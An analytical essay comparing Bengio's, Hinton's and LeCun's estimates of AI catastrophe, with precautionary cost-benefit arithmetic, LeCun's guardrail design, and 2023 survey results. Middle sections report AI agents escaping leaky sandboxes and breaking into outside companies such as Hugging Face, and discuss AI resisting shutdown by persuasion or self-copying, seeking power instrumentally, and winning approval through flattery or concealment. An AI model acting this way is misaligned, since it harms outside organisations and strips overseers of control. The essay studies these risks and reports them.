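Bengio also tends to answer questions about likelihood by explaining what could go wrong. When a World Economic Forum interviewer suggested that Bengio was pretty sure AI would become a dangerous animal, he repeated his argument about self-preservation and added that if an AI copied itself onto many computers, people could not simply pull the plug. Listeners learn more about the danger from this answer than they would from "20%", but they don't learn how likely it is.

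Lists that still give Bengio's p(doom) as 20% use an estimate more than three years old. His public statements don't show whether he would give a higher or lower number today. It might be higher because AI agents have since broken out of their test environments, or lower because he now has more faith in a technical solution.

### The precautionary rule

Bengio's 1% remark is a precautionary argument: a small or unknown chance of an enormous loss is enough to justify protective action. It can be written as a rule. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of the risk that some measure would remove, and *C* the cost of the measure. Then people should act when

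*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*.

Dividing both sides by *L* × *r* gives the lowest probability at which the measure is worth its cost:

*p* > *C* / (*L* × *r*).

Suppose that a safety programme costs $100 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $1,000 trillion. A tenth of $1,000 trillion is $100 trillion, and the programme costs 0.1% of that, so anyone who thinks the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.1% should support it. Two people who put the chance at 1% and 20% don't need to settle which of them is right, because both estimates are far above 0.1%. The programme would be worth up to $1 trillion at 1% and up to $20 trillion at Bengio's 20%.

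The threshold depends heavily on the other quantities, as these invented cases show:

| Case | Cost | Loss | Share of risk removed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The programme above | $100 billion | $1,000 trillion | 1/10 | 0.1% |
| A much less effective programme | $100 billion | $1,000 trillion | 1/1,000 | 10% |
| A smaller catastrophe | $100 billion | $50 trillion | 1/10 | 2% |
| A one-year delay to advanced AI | $50 trillion | $1,000 trillion | 1/10 | 50% |
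| A loss a million times larger | $100 billion | $1 billion trillion | 1/10 | One in a billion |

Bengio's own standard is stricter than the rule. He called a 1% chance unacceptable without saying what it would cost to remove, and he applied the same percentage to extinction and to the destruction of democracies. Under the rule, the two would have different thresholds unless the losses were equal, and a 1% chance of the table's smaller catastrophe would not justify the programme.

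Bengio defended precaution more fully in the FAQ. He noted that people prepare for pandemics without knowing when the next one will come, and he called for "agnostic prudence" as the sensible response to not knowing whether some obstacle will hold AI back. He also mentioned the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, which went ahead despite uncertainty about whether it would set fire to the atmosphere. The scientists' survival doesn't show that they were right to take the risk.

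### Does the rule avoid the need for a number?

The precautionary argument still requires a probability, though a less exact one than a p(doom). Anyone who makes the argument must believe that the probability of catastrophe is above the threshold and have some idea of how much a given measure would reduce it. Someone who thinks the probability is one in a million would value removing a tenth of the risk at only $100 million, and could reasonably oppose the $100 billion programme.

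There are serious arguments for probabilities that low. Suppose deaths from AI disasters follow a power law in which any disaster has at most a one-in-ten chance of growing to ten times the size. Then even if an AI disaster that killed 800,000 people were certain, the chance of one that killed all eight billion would be at most 1 in 10,000, well under the 0.1% threshold. Bengio's scenarios don't fit that pattern well, because a superhuman system with a reason to eliminate people would not stop at the death toll of a typical disaster. But Bengio and a sceptic would have to argue about whether the pattern applies, because the threshold rule doesn't settle that.

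Bengio argues that uncertainty about extinction is no reason to ignore it, because "uncertain" does not mean "unlikely." If a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, people should work out the details instead of dismissing it. This is a good reason to fund research but a weaker reason for far more expensive measures, since a plausible scenario can still be too improbable to justify them.

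He also appealed to other experts, many of whom think the chance of harm on this scale is "far from negligible". So he relies on his colleagues' rough probabilities, even if he doesn't state one himself.

### Can it justify too much?

The last row of the table shows a familiar problem with the rule, which recommends spending $100 billion to reduce a one-in-a-billion risk if the loss is large enough. The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued similarly that people should believe in God because any chance of an infinite reward, however small, outweighs any finite cost. Critics of AI safety often say that it rests on the same reasoning. Bengio answers this objection, among others, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024).

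Philosophy Now's *Pascals Artificial Intelligence Wager* suggests limiting the argument by ignoring any risk below some threshold of plausibility. This might exclude the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, but not the risk from AI. A threshold prevents absurd conclusions, but people still have to estimate probabilities to decide where to put it.

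*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that people can reason tolerably well about chances of 1 in 100, and even 1 in 10,000 if they have learned to think with numbers, but mostly confuse themselves at 1 in a billion. Bengio's 1% and 20% are both well inside the range people can reason about. The comparison with Pascal's wager is therefore unfair to anyone who really believes the risk is a few percent, though it does apply to someone who defends a tiny probability by claiming an ever larger loss.

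If preventing extinction justifies almost any measure, a government could also use the rule to defend constant surveillance of everyone. Bengio addressed this objection in the FAQ, where an imagined critic describes people with cameras around their necks and AI monitoring every keystroke. He replied that reducing the risk from AI requires protecting democracy and human rights. An authoritarian government, he wrote, cares mainly about its own power and lacks the checks that would stop it from acting on false beliefs, such as the belief that its leaders would be safe if something went wrong with AI.

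In terms of the rule, Bengio thinks that mass surveillance would do enormous harm and might reduce the risk only slightly, or even increase it. That is a sound reply to the extreme case. He accepts more limited controls, and points out that democracies already regulate weapons, monitor large flows of money and restrict human cloning. He also proposed in-person registration for internet accounts that let their users act online, which many people would consider a serious loss of privacy. Nobody can use the rule to compare that loss with a probability of extinction without assigning a value to privacy.

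### What would delay cost?

Advanced AI might bring enormous benefits, so delaying it also has a cost. Rosenblatt (2024), in *Yoshua Bengio*, quotes a passage from Bengio's 2024 post that mentions estimates of "quadrillions of dollars of net present value" at stake. One quadrillion dollars is $1,000 trillion, the same as the loss in the worked example. For people who expect AI to be worth that much and discount the future at 5% a year, a one-year delay would cost about $50 trillion. If that delay removed a tenth of the risk, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe were above 50%.

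By that calculation, even Bengio's 20% would not justify the delay. But the only loss it counts in a catastrophe is the economic benefits of AI. If human extinction is ten times as bad as losing those benefits, the threshold falls to 5%, which is between his 1% and his 20%. Which of his numbers is right therefore matters a good deal for expensive measures.

Bengio would object to the size of the delay. The only systems he wants to limit access to are superhuman ones that nobody has shown to be safe. He wrote that existing AI is useful and that people should develop specialised systems faster for the good of society, because such systems don't understand the world broadly enough to escape human control. If only a tenth of the benefits had to wait for a year, the cost would drop to $5 trillion. He also thinks slower progress would reduce the danger by giving people and institutions time to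 adapt.

A harder version of the objection is that if careful countries slowed down while reckless ones continued, there would be fewer good AI systems to defend against bad ones. Bengio called this an important point. He expected rogue developers to have less money and fewer leading scientists, partly because they would be working in secret. He also wanted an international organisation to build safe AI that could help with defence. His reply is more convincing for small groups than for a rich state that refuses to sign a treaty, against which he could offer only monitoring and punishment by other governments.

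Bengio responded to the claim that it is already too late to stop superhuman AI by comparing himself to climate activists, who carry on because they can still reduce future harm. He concluded "better safe than sorry". But the case for acting also depends on the chance of success, as the table shows. To justify a $100 billion programme that removed only a thousandth of the risk, the chance of catastrophe would have to be at least 10%.

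### The documents he signs and leads

Shortly before he gave the 20% estimate, Bengio signed a warning that gave no probability. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk in May 2023, with Hinton's and Bengio's names at the top. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

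The Center explained that people found it difficult to raise the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that it had kept the statement short to overcome this and open up discussion. It also wanted to publicize how many experts took those risks seriously. Including a percentage would have hindered these aims. According to If Anyone Builds It, the signatories include Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, who has put the probability of doom above 80%, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, who once guessed maybe 5%, maybe 50%. Both could sign a statement about priorities, but they would have had difficulty agreeing on a probability to include in it.

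The statement implies that the risk is more than negligible, because nobody would rank a one-in-a-billion danger with nuclear war, but it doesn't specify how large the risk is. The signatures are good evidence that many experts considered extinction a serious possibility, but they don't show whether those experts agreed on its probability.

In 2024 Bengio, Hinton and other researchers published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. They warned that uncontrolled AI could lead to large-scale loss of life and even human extinction, but they gave no probability. Among other measures, they called for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. Spending that much makes sense only if the risk is substantial, so their recommendation depends on a judgment of likelihood that they didn't state.

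Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which has to represent the views of a large international panel as well as those of its writers. The 2025 edition reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but considered it severe enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition found that current systems cannot cause a loss of control, and it also describes disagreement about future systems. Neither edition gives an overall probability of catastrophe.

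A panel like this can report its members' views more accurately by describing their disagreement than by giving a single number. If half the members put the chance at 1% and half put it at 39%, the average would be 20%, the same as Bengio's old estimate, but none of them would believe it. However, "modest likelihood" could mean 2% to one reader and 20% to another, and under the precautionary rule they might support very different policies.

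The panel doesn't recommend policies either, as Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* reported when the 2026 edition came out. The writers hoped to make policymakers aware of the problems and start serious conversations among them. Bengio told Transformer that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, so the response was "in the hands of the policymakers". A minister who wanted to apply the precautionary rule would have to look elsewhere for the probability and for the effect and cost of each measure.

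Bengio's most recent joint warning, in October 2026, was about a nearer danger, AI models capable of cyberattacks. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes an open letter that he and Hinton signed with scientists from 34 countries. The signatories wanted companies to isolate such models from outside networks at first, and they proposed an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents. They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, a month after six large companies had signed a White House agreement with no formal means of enforcement.

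The letter's signatories wrote that without immediate changes "such incidents will continue to occur", and that future ones would be far more damaging to critical infrastructure, according to The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026). News reports of the letter include no percentage, but its wording is in a sense stronger than any of Bengio's figures, since "will" leaves almost no room for doubt.

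The signatories had better grounds for confidence about this than anyone has about extinction. The Canadian Press lists eight breaches of outside organisations by AI models: one by OpenAI's agents, three by Anthropic's models, one by a Meta model and three by Google's. That is too few to calculate a reliable rate, and companies may not have disclosed others, but the known cases show that such breaches happen. Future cases will show whether the signatories were right that the damage would grow.

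The incidents establish much less about Bengio's larger fear. A model that breaks out of a badly secured test is some evidence for statement C in his 2023 poll, that people will build systems that act dangerously on their own, and against statement D, that existing defences will hold. But a superhuman system would have to do far more than break into a company to cause a global catastrophe. LeCun did not sign the letter, and Reuters reports that he sees the incidents mainly as engineering failures rather than signs of an existential risk.

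## What does Yann LeCun reject, the numbers or the danger itself?

LeCun rejects both, but mainly the danger. He considers any probability of AI catastrophe a wild guess, but he also says such a catastrophe is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Press reports attribute an even lower estimate to him, below the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity. He does not appear to have called such probabilities meaningless in any widely reported statement. His confidence comes from a technical argument about how people will build advanced AI, and Hinton's and Bengio's arguments conflict with most of its steps.

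### What he has said

| Date | Where | Words or figure | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Social media | "Utterly impossible" | AI improving itself to superintelligence almost at once |
| June 2023 | Fortune | "Preposterously ridiculous" | An existential threat from AI |
| April 2024 | TechRadar | Under 0.01%; less likely than an asteroid | AI wiping out humanity |
| October 2024 | The Wall Street Journal | "Complete B.S." | AI becoming smart enough to threaten humanity |
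| May 2026 | Axios | "Extremely destructive" | Fears of extinction |
| September 2026 | Axios | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | p(doom) |
| October 2026 | Fortune | Not worried "at all" | AI wiping out humanity |
| October 2026 | Fortune | "Zero concerns" | AI agents escaping their test environments |

In a Facebook exchange in spring 2023, LeCun told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson answered that Bengio had signed the open letter calling for a pause, and that Hinton had just called the outcome "not inconceivable". By the end of the year, Bengio had said 20% and Hinton about 10%, so LeCun had misjudged his fellow laureates. In the exchange, LeCun also used probability in the ordinary way, to say that something is unlikely.

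In June, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported that LeCun had called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". He still held this view in October 2024, when he told The Wall Street Journal that the idea was "complete B.S.", a remark TechSpot repeated.

The headline of Forlini's Fortune interview applies LeCun's phrase "zero concerns" to human extinction, but in the article it refers to the recent incidents with rogue AI agents. He said he wasn't worried "at all" about extinction. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, kept the two remarks apart. Neither remark gives a probability, because someone can be unworried by a risk of one in a thousand, as most drivers are.

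LeCun came closest to calling the whole question empty in 2023. Until somebody had a "semi credible design" for a superhuman machine, he wrote, people arguing about its safety were "discussing the sex of angels", an old expression for a pointless theological dispute. But he immediately went on to make a confident forecast that, at worst, people would fail to make such systems safe and so wouldn't deploy them. If that is the worst case, the probability of catastrophe is zero.

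Axios paraphrases the remark that any guess is a wild one and gives no date for it. The remark implies that the numbers are unreliable, which is a milder criticism than calling them meaningless, because a wild guess can still be about something real, such as the number of sweets in a jar.

### What his comparisons imply

An asteroid would have to be roughly ten kilometres across to threaten human extinction, like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. In round figures, one that size hits the Earth every 100 million years. The chance in any one century is then

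100 ÷ 100,000,000 = 1 in 1,000,000, or 0.0001%.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord also puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet this century at about one in a million. He puts the chance from AI at one in ten, which is 100,000 times higher, whereas LeCun considers AI the less likely of the two.

The figure of under 0.01% comes from TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, which gives it alongside the asteroid comparison as if the two were equivalent. But 0.01% is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the chance of an extinction-sized impact. An estimate of 1 in 20,000 for the risk from AI would be under 0.01% and still be fifty times the chance of such an impact.

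The "<0.01%" figure and LeCun's asteroid comparison would nearly agree if he meant a smaller asteroid. An asteroid about a kilometre across hits Earth roughly every 500,000 years, or 0.02% per century, but it would probably leave many survivors. It seems more likely that somebody else turned his comparison into a percentage without calculating the odds. Lists that give "<0.01%" as LeCun's p(doom) should therefore say that the figure is attributed to him rather than present it as his own estimate.

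The nuclear comparison is much looser. Suppose "a lot less likely" means a tenth as likely. Ord puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe this century at about 0.1%, and a tenth of that is 0.01%. But "nuclear Holocaust" could also mean any full-scale nuclear war. If the chance of that is 1% a year, the chance over a century is about 63%, and a tenth of that is about 6%, not far below Hinton's 10%. LeCun's remark fits either number, because he didn't say how likely he thinks nuclear war is.

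### Can he hold both positions?

LeCun thinks that nobody can calculate the probability of AI catastrophe and that it is close to zero. These views are consistent, because people often know that something is very unlikely without being able to calculate how unlikely. For example, nobody can calculate the chance that a particular retired accountant will win next year's Tour de France, but people know enough about how cyclists win the race to rule out a figure as high as 10%. In the same way, an estimate of nearly zero for AI catastrophe need not be as wild a guess as 20%.

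LeCun can hold both positions in the same way if he has an argument that rules out the higher numbers for AI. How good that argument must be depends on how low a probability he wants to defend. Let *q* be the chance that his argument is wrong, and *r* the chance of catastrophe if it is wrong. Then

overall probability ≥ *q* × *r*.

Suppose *r* is 10%, the low end of Hinton's range. To keep the overall probability below a ceiling, *q* has to be below ten times that ceiling:

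| Claim | Ceiling for the century | Confidence he needs in his argument |
|---|---|---|
| Less likely than an extinction-sized asteroid | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.999% |
| Under 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% |
| A tenth as likely as nuclear war, at 1% a year | About 6% | About 40% |

Hardly any argument about a machine nobody has built deserves 99.999% confidence. Someone that sure would expect to be wrong about only one such argument in 100,000, yet LeCun himself says AI researchers have misjudged the difficulty of their field for 70 years. Even an argument that is more likely wrong than right can support the looser reading of his nuclear comparison. So the two positions are easy to reconcile if he means "a few percent at most", but not if he means "less likely than an asteroid".

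### Would an intelligent machine want power?

LeCun called the idea of AI taking over the world "a projection of human nature on machines", in remarks to the BBC that TechSpot reported in June 2023. People associate intelligence with ambition because they have seen both in other people. Humans evolved in groups where status and power helped them survive and have children, but machines have no such history. Intelligence helps a machine reach a goal but doesn't give it one. LeCun concluded that machines would have to be "specifically designed" to dominate people, whereas "we will obviously design them to not do so".

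Hinton and Bengio can accept nearly all of this, because neither thinks a machine needs an inborn wish for power. They argue that it would seek power only as an instrumental goal, a step towards something else, as Hinton's traveller heads for an airport to reach a destination. LeCun's point about human nature doesn't rebut that argument.

LeCun did address unintended harm, since the idea he called preposterous in 2023 included machines that destroy humanity "through negligence". But engineers often produce harmful side effects without designing them. His objection to the word "inevitably" in the same sentence is stronger, because the argument about instrumental goals shows only that seeking power would often be useful. A system with a narrow task and an hour to finish it may have little use for power. How strong the tendency would be in a real machine is an open question, and LeCun's near-zero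 estimate depends on it being very weak or easy to remove.

### What language models lack

LeCun also thinks today's systems are the wrong kind of machine to be a threat. In his view, quoted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, large language models are not the way to superhuman intelligence. He argues that fluent text makes people overestimate the system behind it. In an April lecture, covered in *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said these systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and that almost none of them can predict the results of their own actions.

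If a system can't foresee what its actions will do, it can't carry out a long plan to take over the world. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't cover everything Hinton fears. His examples are a system that causes chaos by talking to people and one that carries out cyberattacks, and neither needs any grasp of the physical world. LeCun's premise about reasoning also soon became less convincing. He told Axios in May 2026 that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning", and by that autumn AI systems had solved mathematical problems that had been open for generations. Mathematics is a different skill from predicting the effects of an action, but it is a natural test of reasoning.

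LeCun doesn't think these limits make the systems safe. He told the audience at Brown that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous". He seems to mean that an agent could do damage by accident because it doesn't understand what it is doing. He objects to the claim that such damage could end in extinction.

LeCun's view of language models mostly supports a forecast about timing. He said at Brown that in five years researchers might, at best, be convinced that they were on a good path towards human-level intelligence. Hinton thinks superintelligence could be ten years away or less. Suppose LeCun gave superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving within a decade and Hinton gave it 50%. If they agreed on everything else, Hinton's estimate of the risk for the decade would be ten times LeCun's. But Hinton accepted about 10% for that period, and the asteroid comparison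 works out at 1 in 10 million, so timing would explain very little of the millionfold gap between them.

We also can't infer anything about the machines that might replace language models from the limits of language models. *Munk AI debate*, an analysis of a 2023 public debate in which LeCun faced Bengio, summarises his view as being that other research, such as his own, could produce the kind of AI under discussion. He therefore needs a separate reason to believe that his own machines would be safe.

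### Objectives and guardrails

LeCun's reason is that he would build them differently. At Brown he described a world model as a system that predicts how an imagined action would change the current state of the world. A machine can plan with such a model by comparing the predicted results of different actions. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* adds a module that scores those results. Designers fix part of the score in advance, and the machine can't change that part by learning.

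In simplified form, let *s* be the current state, *a* an action, and *f*(*s*, *a*) the state that the world model predicts. The machine picks the action that

minimises *T*(*f*(*s*, *a*)), provided that *G*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) = 0,

where *T* measures how much of the task remains and *G* counts broken guardrails. A household robot fetching coffee might consider walking straight across the kitchen, predict that it would knock over a child, and go round instead. The safety rule applies to every action before the robot takes it. LeCun's complaint about language models is that they have no such step, so their developers have to train good behaviour into them and hope that it holds in new situations.

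This is an advantage if it works, but it can fail in at least two ways. The world model may be wrong, so that the robot doesn't foresee the collision, or *G* may leave something out. It is very hard to turn "Don't harm people" into a score for every possible state of the world. A rule against injuring people would permit locking them in the house, and a machine that is good at minimising *T* will find such gaps if they make its task easier. If designers instead train *G* on examples of what people approve of, they bring back the problem that Bengio describes in today's systems, which can win approval by flattery or concealment.

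Hinton's carbon dioxide example applies here too, because a machine that understood that people want to stay alive would act on that knowledge only if its objective required it to. The safety of LeCun's design therefore depends entirely on getting the objective right. LeCun also says current systems are unthreatening partly because they can't predict the consequences of their actions. His design would remove that weakness, and a machine that can predict consequences can also predict how useful more control would be.

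Bengio doesn't think the problem is hopeless, and he founded LawZero to find a safer design. He and LeCun agree that the design matters and that the leading companies have chosen a bad one. But LeCun treats it as obvious that engineers will arrive at a safe design, while Bengio thinks they could fail, or that somebody could deliberately give a capable machine a catastrophic goal. The guardrails LeCun wants designers to fix in advance would not prevent such deliberate misuse, because another designer could leave them out.

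### Jet engines and off switches

Using his favourite analogy, LeCun told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made jets extremely reliable, and he expects AI to develop in the same way, through systems that gradually become more capable. One of these systems might be as clever as a rat, but it would still run in a data centre with an off switch. "If you realize it's not safe you just don't build it," he said.

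The analogy is good evidence that people can make a dangerous machine safe without first having a complete theory of its safety. But engineers improved jet engines by studying the ones that failed, and those engines couldn't resist being shut down. Hinton and Bengio think a sufficiently capable AI might resist, by persuading its operators not to switch it off or by copying itself to computers where the off switch has no effect. If people can't reverse the first serious failure, they won't have the chance to build an improved version.

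LeCun's analogy therefore depends on progress being slow enough to give people warning. If years passed between a rat-like machine and a cat-like one, engineers would have time to notice problems. LeCun calls a sudden leap to superintelligence "utterly impossible", and a leap within days may well be very unlikely. But a leap over several months is easier to believe, and it might still be too fast for companies and governments to respond.

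His advice not to build unsafe systems also assumes that everyone will follow it. Suppose ten developers can each build a dangerous system, and each has a 95% chance of noticing the danger and stopping. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten stop is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead. Bengio calls for international rules to address this problem. LeCun would have to answer that developers are far more reliable than 95%, or that one developer's mistakes would not be catastrophic for everyone else.

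### The leaky sandboxes

The incidents of 2026 tested how reliable developers are. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing them to. LeCun told Forlini, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He said the sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep software from affecting anything outside, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

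Others share LeCun's diagnosis. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face incident. Forlini also cites an OpenAI safety researcher who blamed the labs' weak grasp of cybersecurity but listed it among the main reasons that AI may cause "great harm to the world". Although LeCun is reassured that companies can fix bad security, the researcher is alarmed that they haven't done so.

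A leaky sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they then broke into another company. If they did it because it helped with their assigned task, then LeCun is right that they had no will of their own, and Bengio is right that an ordinary task can lead a system to do things nobody wanted. The two accounts are compatible, but they differ over what happens when the agents become more capable. A sandbox that would have held in July might not hold against a system that is much better at finding holes.

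LeCun's explanation also creates a problem for his own case. He expects people to design advanced AI safely because they obviously should. It was just as obvious that AI labs should run their agents in a secure sandbox, and by his account they did it horribly. He could fairly reply that labs will learn from failures this small, which is how jet engines became safe. If he is right, such incidents should become rarer and milder, but the letter that Hinton and Bengio signed the same month predicts the opposite unless companies change course.

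### Whose interests?

Critics have long suspected that LeCun says what suits his employer. He was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made his "complete B.S." remark in 2024, and PC Gamer, in a headline, called it the attitude to expect "from any company with so much skin in the AI game". He also opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated models like Meta's. Critics online had already quoted the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that people struggle to grasp a point if they are paid to miss it.

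Meta certainly had a commercial reason to prefer LeCun's view. But the evidence that this caused his view is weak, because he has kept saying the same things, if anything more bluntly, since he left the company at the end of 2025. Nine months after leaving, he said he was not worried "at all".

LeCun has a new stake in AMI Labs, which had raised more than $1 billion by April 2026 to develop world models. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists his position there, so he isn't hiding it. His stake gives him a clear reason to call language models a dead end. When he told the audience at Brown that the industry's bet on reaching human-level intelligence with them was "complete BS", he was describing his competitors. He has less reason to deny that AI could cause extinction. A founder selling a safer kind of AI could profit from saying that the existing kind might kill everyone,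 but LeCun doesn't say that.

LeCun makes similar accusations against others. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he told people to ignore AI chief executives because they have "a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful. They clearly have such an interest. But in October he also told Forlini that when Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI say AI could kill everyone, it is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He can consistently believe both, because exaggerating a product's power may attract investors, while warning that it is deadly frightens the public. Still, if the warnings are terrible marketing, a wish to sell more AI doesn't explain them.

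LeCun explains Amodei's position differently, calling him "completely deluded". He blames effective altruism, a philosophical movement that gives a lot of attention to dangers from AI. He calls it "super toxic" and says its followers in the labs suffer from "paranoia". As evidence of Amodei's ties to the movement, he pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, the president of Anthropic, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the movement's large funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views.

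Forlini cites a Financial Times report that some staff at the leading labs and at the UK's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. People would be distressed by such a fear whether or not it was justified, so their distress can't show that the fear is paranoid. LeCun told Axios that some teenagers are depressed because they have read that AI will cause extinction, but their depression can't show that the prediction is false either.

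These accusations hardly apply to his fellow laureates. Hinton no longer works for an AI company. Bengio's nonprofit depends on donors who want safer AI, which gives him some stake in the subject, but he was warning about catastrophe two years before he launched the nonprofit.

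## Where do other Turing laureates and AI researchers stand?

Several other Turing laureates have signed warnings about AI, but none of them seems to have published a probability of catastrophe. Thousands of other researchers have given one in surveys. In the largest such survey, in 2023, the median answer was 5%, and answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Hinton and Bengio are therefore more worried than most of their colleagues, and LeCun is less worried than most.

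### Other laureates

| Laureate and award year | Known for | Position | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Barto (2024) | Reinforcement learning | Warns, no number | Signed the Statement on AI Risk |
| Martin Hellman (2015) | Public-key cryptography | Warns, no number | Signed the Statement on AI Risk |
| Joseph Sifakis (2007) | Checking that programs are correct | Warns, no number | Signed the Statement on AI Risk |
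| Andrew Yao (2000) | Theory of computation | Warns, no number | Co-wrote the 2024 *Science* paper with Bengio and Hinton |
| Richard Sutton (2024) | Reinforcement learning | Expects AI to succeed humans and doesn't regard that as a disaster | 2023 talk |
| Judea Pearl (2011) | Reasoning about probability and cause | No clear recent statement found | |

Hellman has spent years trying to estimate the annual risk of nuclear war, so he can hardly object in principle to putting a probability on a catastrophe.

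Sutton shared the 2024 award with Barto for work on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. In his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, he argued that machines will eventually surpass people and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. Someone with that view could give a high probability of AI gaining control and a low probability of catastrophe. LeCun also gives catastrophe a low probability, but because he expects people to stay in charge.

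In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, Pearl suggested that many apocalyptic fears would fade once people built robots capable of moral reasoning. The book came out well before Hinton and Bengio began their warnings, and no clear later statement from him about extinction has turned up.

More than 70 people have won the Turing Award, many for work far from AI, so the views of these six don't show what laureates in general believe. Surveys are better evidence of what AI researchers think.

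### The 2023 survey

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, emailed the researchers it could reach who had published in one of six leading AI venues the year before. It offered them $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies, from 15% of the working addresses.

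Near the end of the survey, each respondent received one of three questions at random. All three asked "What probability do you put on" a named cause leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
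| "Future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

For an earlier question, respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

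### How the wording moved the answers

The question about losing control should have produced lower answers than the one about AI advances in general, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause human extinction. Somebody could also use AI to make a biological weapon, for instance. Yet the median answer to the narrower question was twice as high, and the mean was higher too. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between the means less than 1% of the time.

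Respondents may have found extinction easier to imagine once the question described how it might happen. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented that people often mistakenly judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it.

The 100-year limit lowered the mean by less than two percentage points and left the median unchanged. Perhaps most respondents thought any danger would come within a century, or paid little attention to the limit.

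The mean of 9% on the earlier question is harder to explain. That question assumed that the machines would exist, and "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction. Both should raise the probability, but the mean was little more than half the 16.2% for AI advances in general. Respondents may have given the worst outcome a lower probability because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

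Question wording also changed researchers' timelines. On average, they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date for a 50% chance was 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

Ezra Karger and colleagues found a more extreme case in a related study, which Grace and colleagues discuss. College graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The low estimates came from people who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X".

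Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, doubts that its respondents would drop so far. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she points out that someone who means 0.0001% would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also argues that people who have thought about the subject must have come across other rare events, yet their estimates are no lower. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate was 9% among respondents who had thought about the subject a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it little.

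That difference doesn't prove that thinking about AI makes people more worried, since people who are already worried have more reason to think about it. One of the preprint's figures also looks wrong. The preprint reports that 71% of those who had thought most about AI gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, but it also reports a median of 5% on the same question for what seems to be the same group. If 71% had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too.

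The median answer was at least 5% in every version of the survey question, which is good evidence that many researchers consider the risk more than negligible. But a change of wording moved the median between 5% and 10%, so the survey is poor evidence that the field's estimate is 5% rather than 10%.

### Why the mean is three times the median

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order. The mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. A few very high answers can raise the mean a lot without changing the median.

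Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities:

0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 70%.

The fifth and sixth answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 163, so the mean is 16.3%. The two most worried researchers contribute 120 of the 163 points. If the highest answer rose from 70% to 99%, the mean would rise to 19.2% and the median would stay at 5%.

The real answers were distributed similarly. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%. Since no answer can be below 0%, no one could balance a 70% answer with one equally far below the median.

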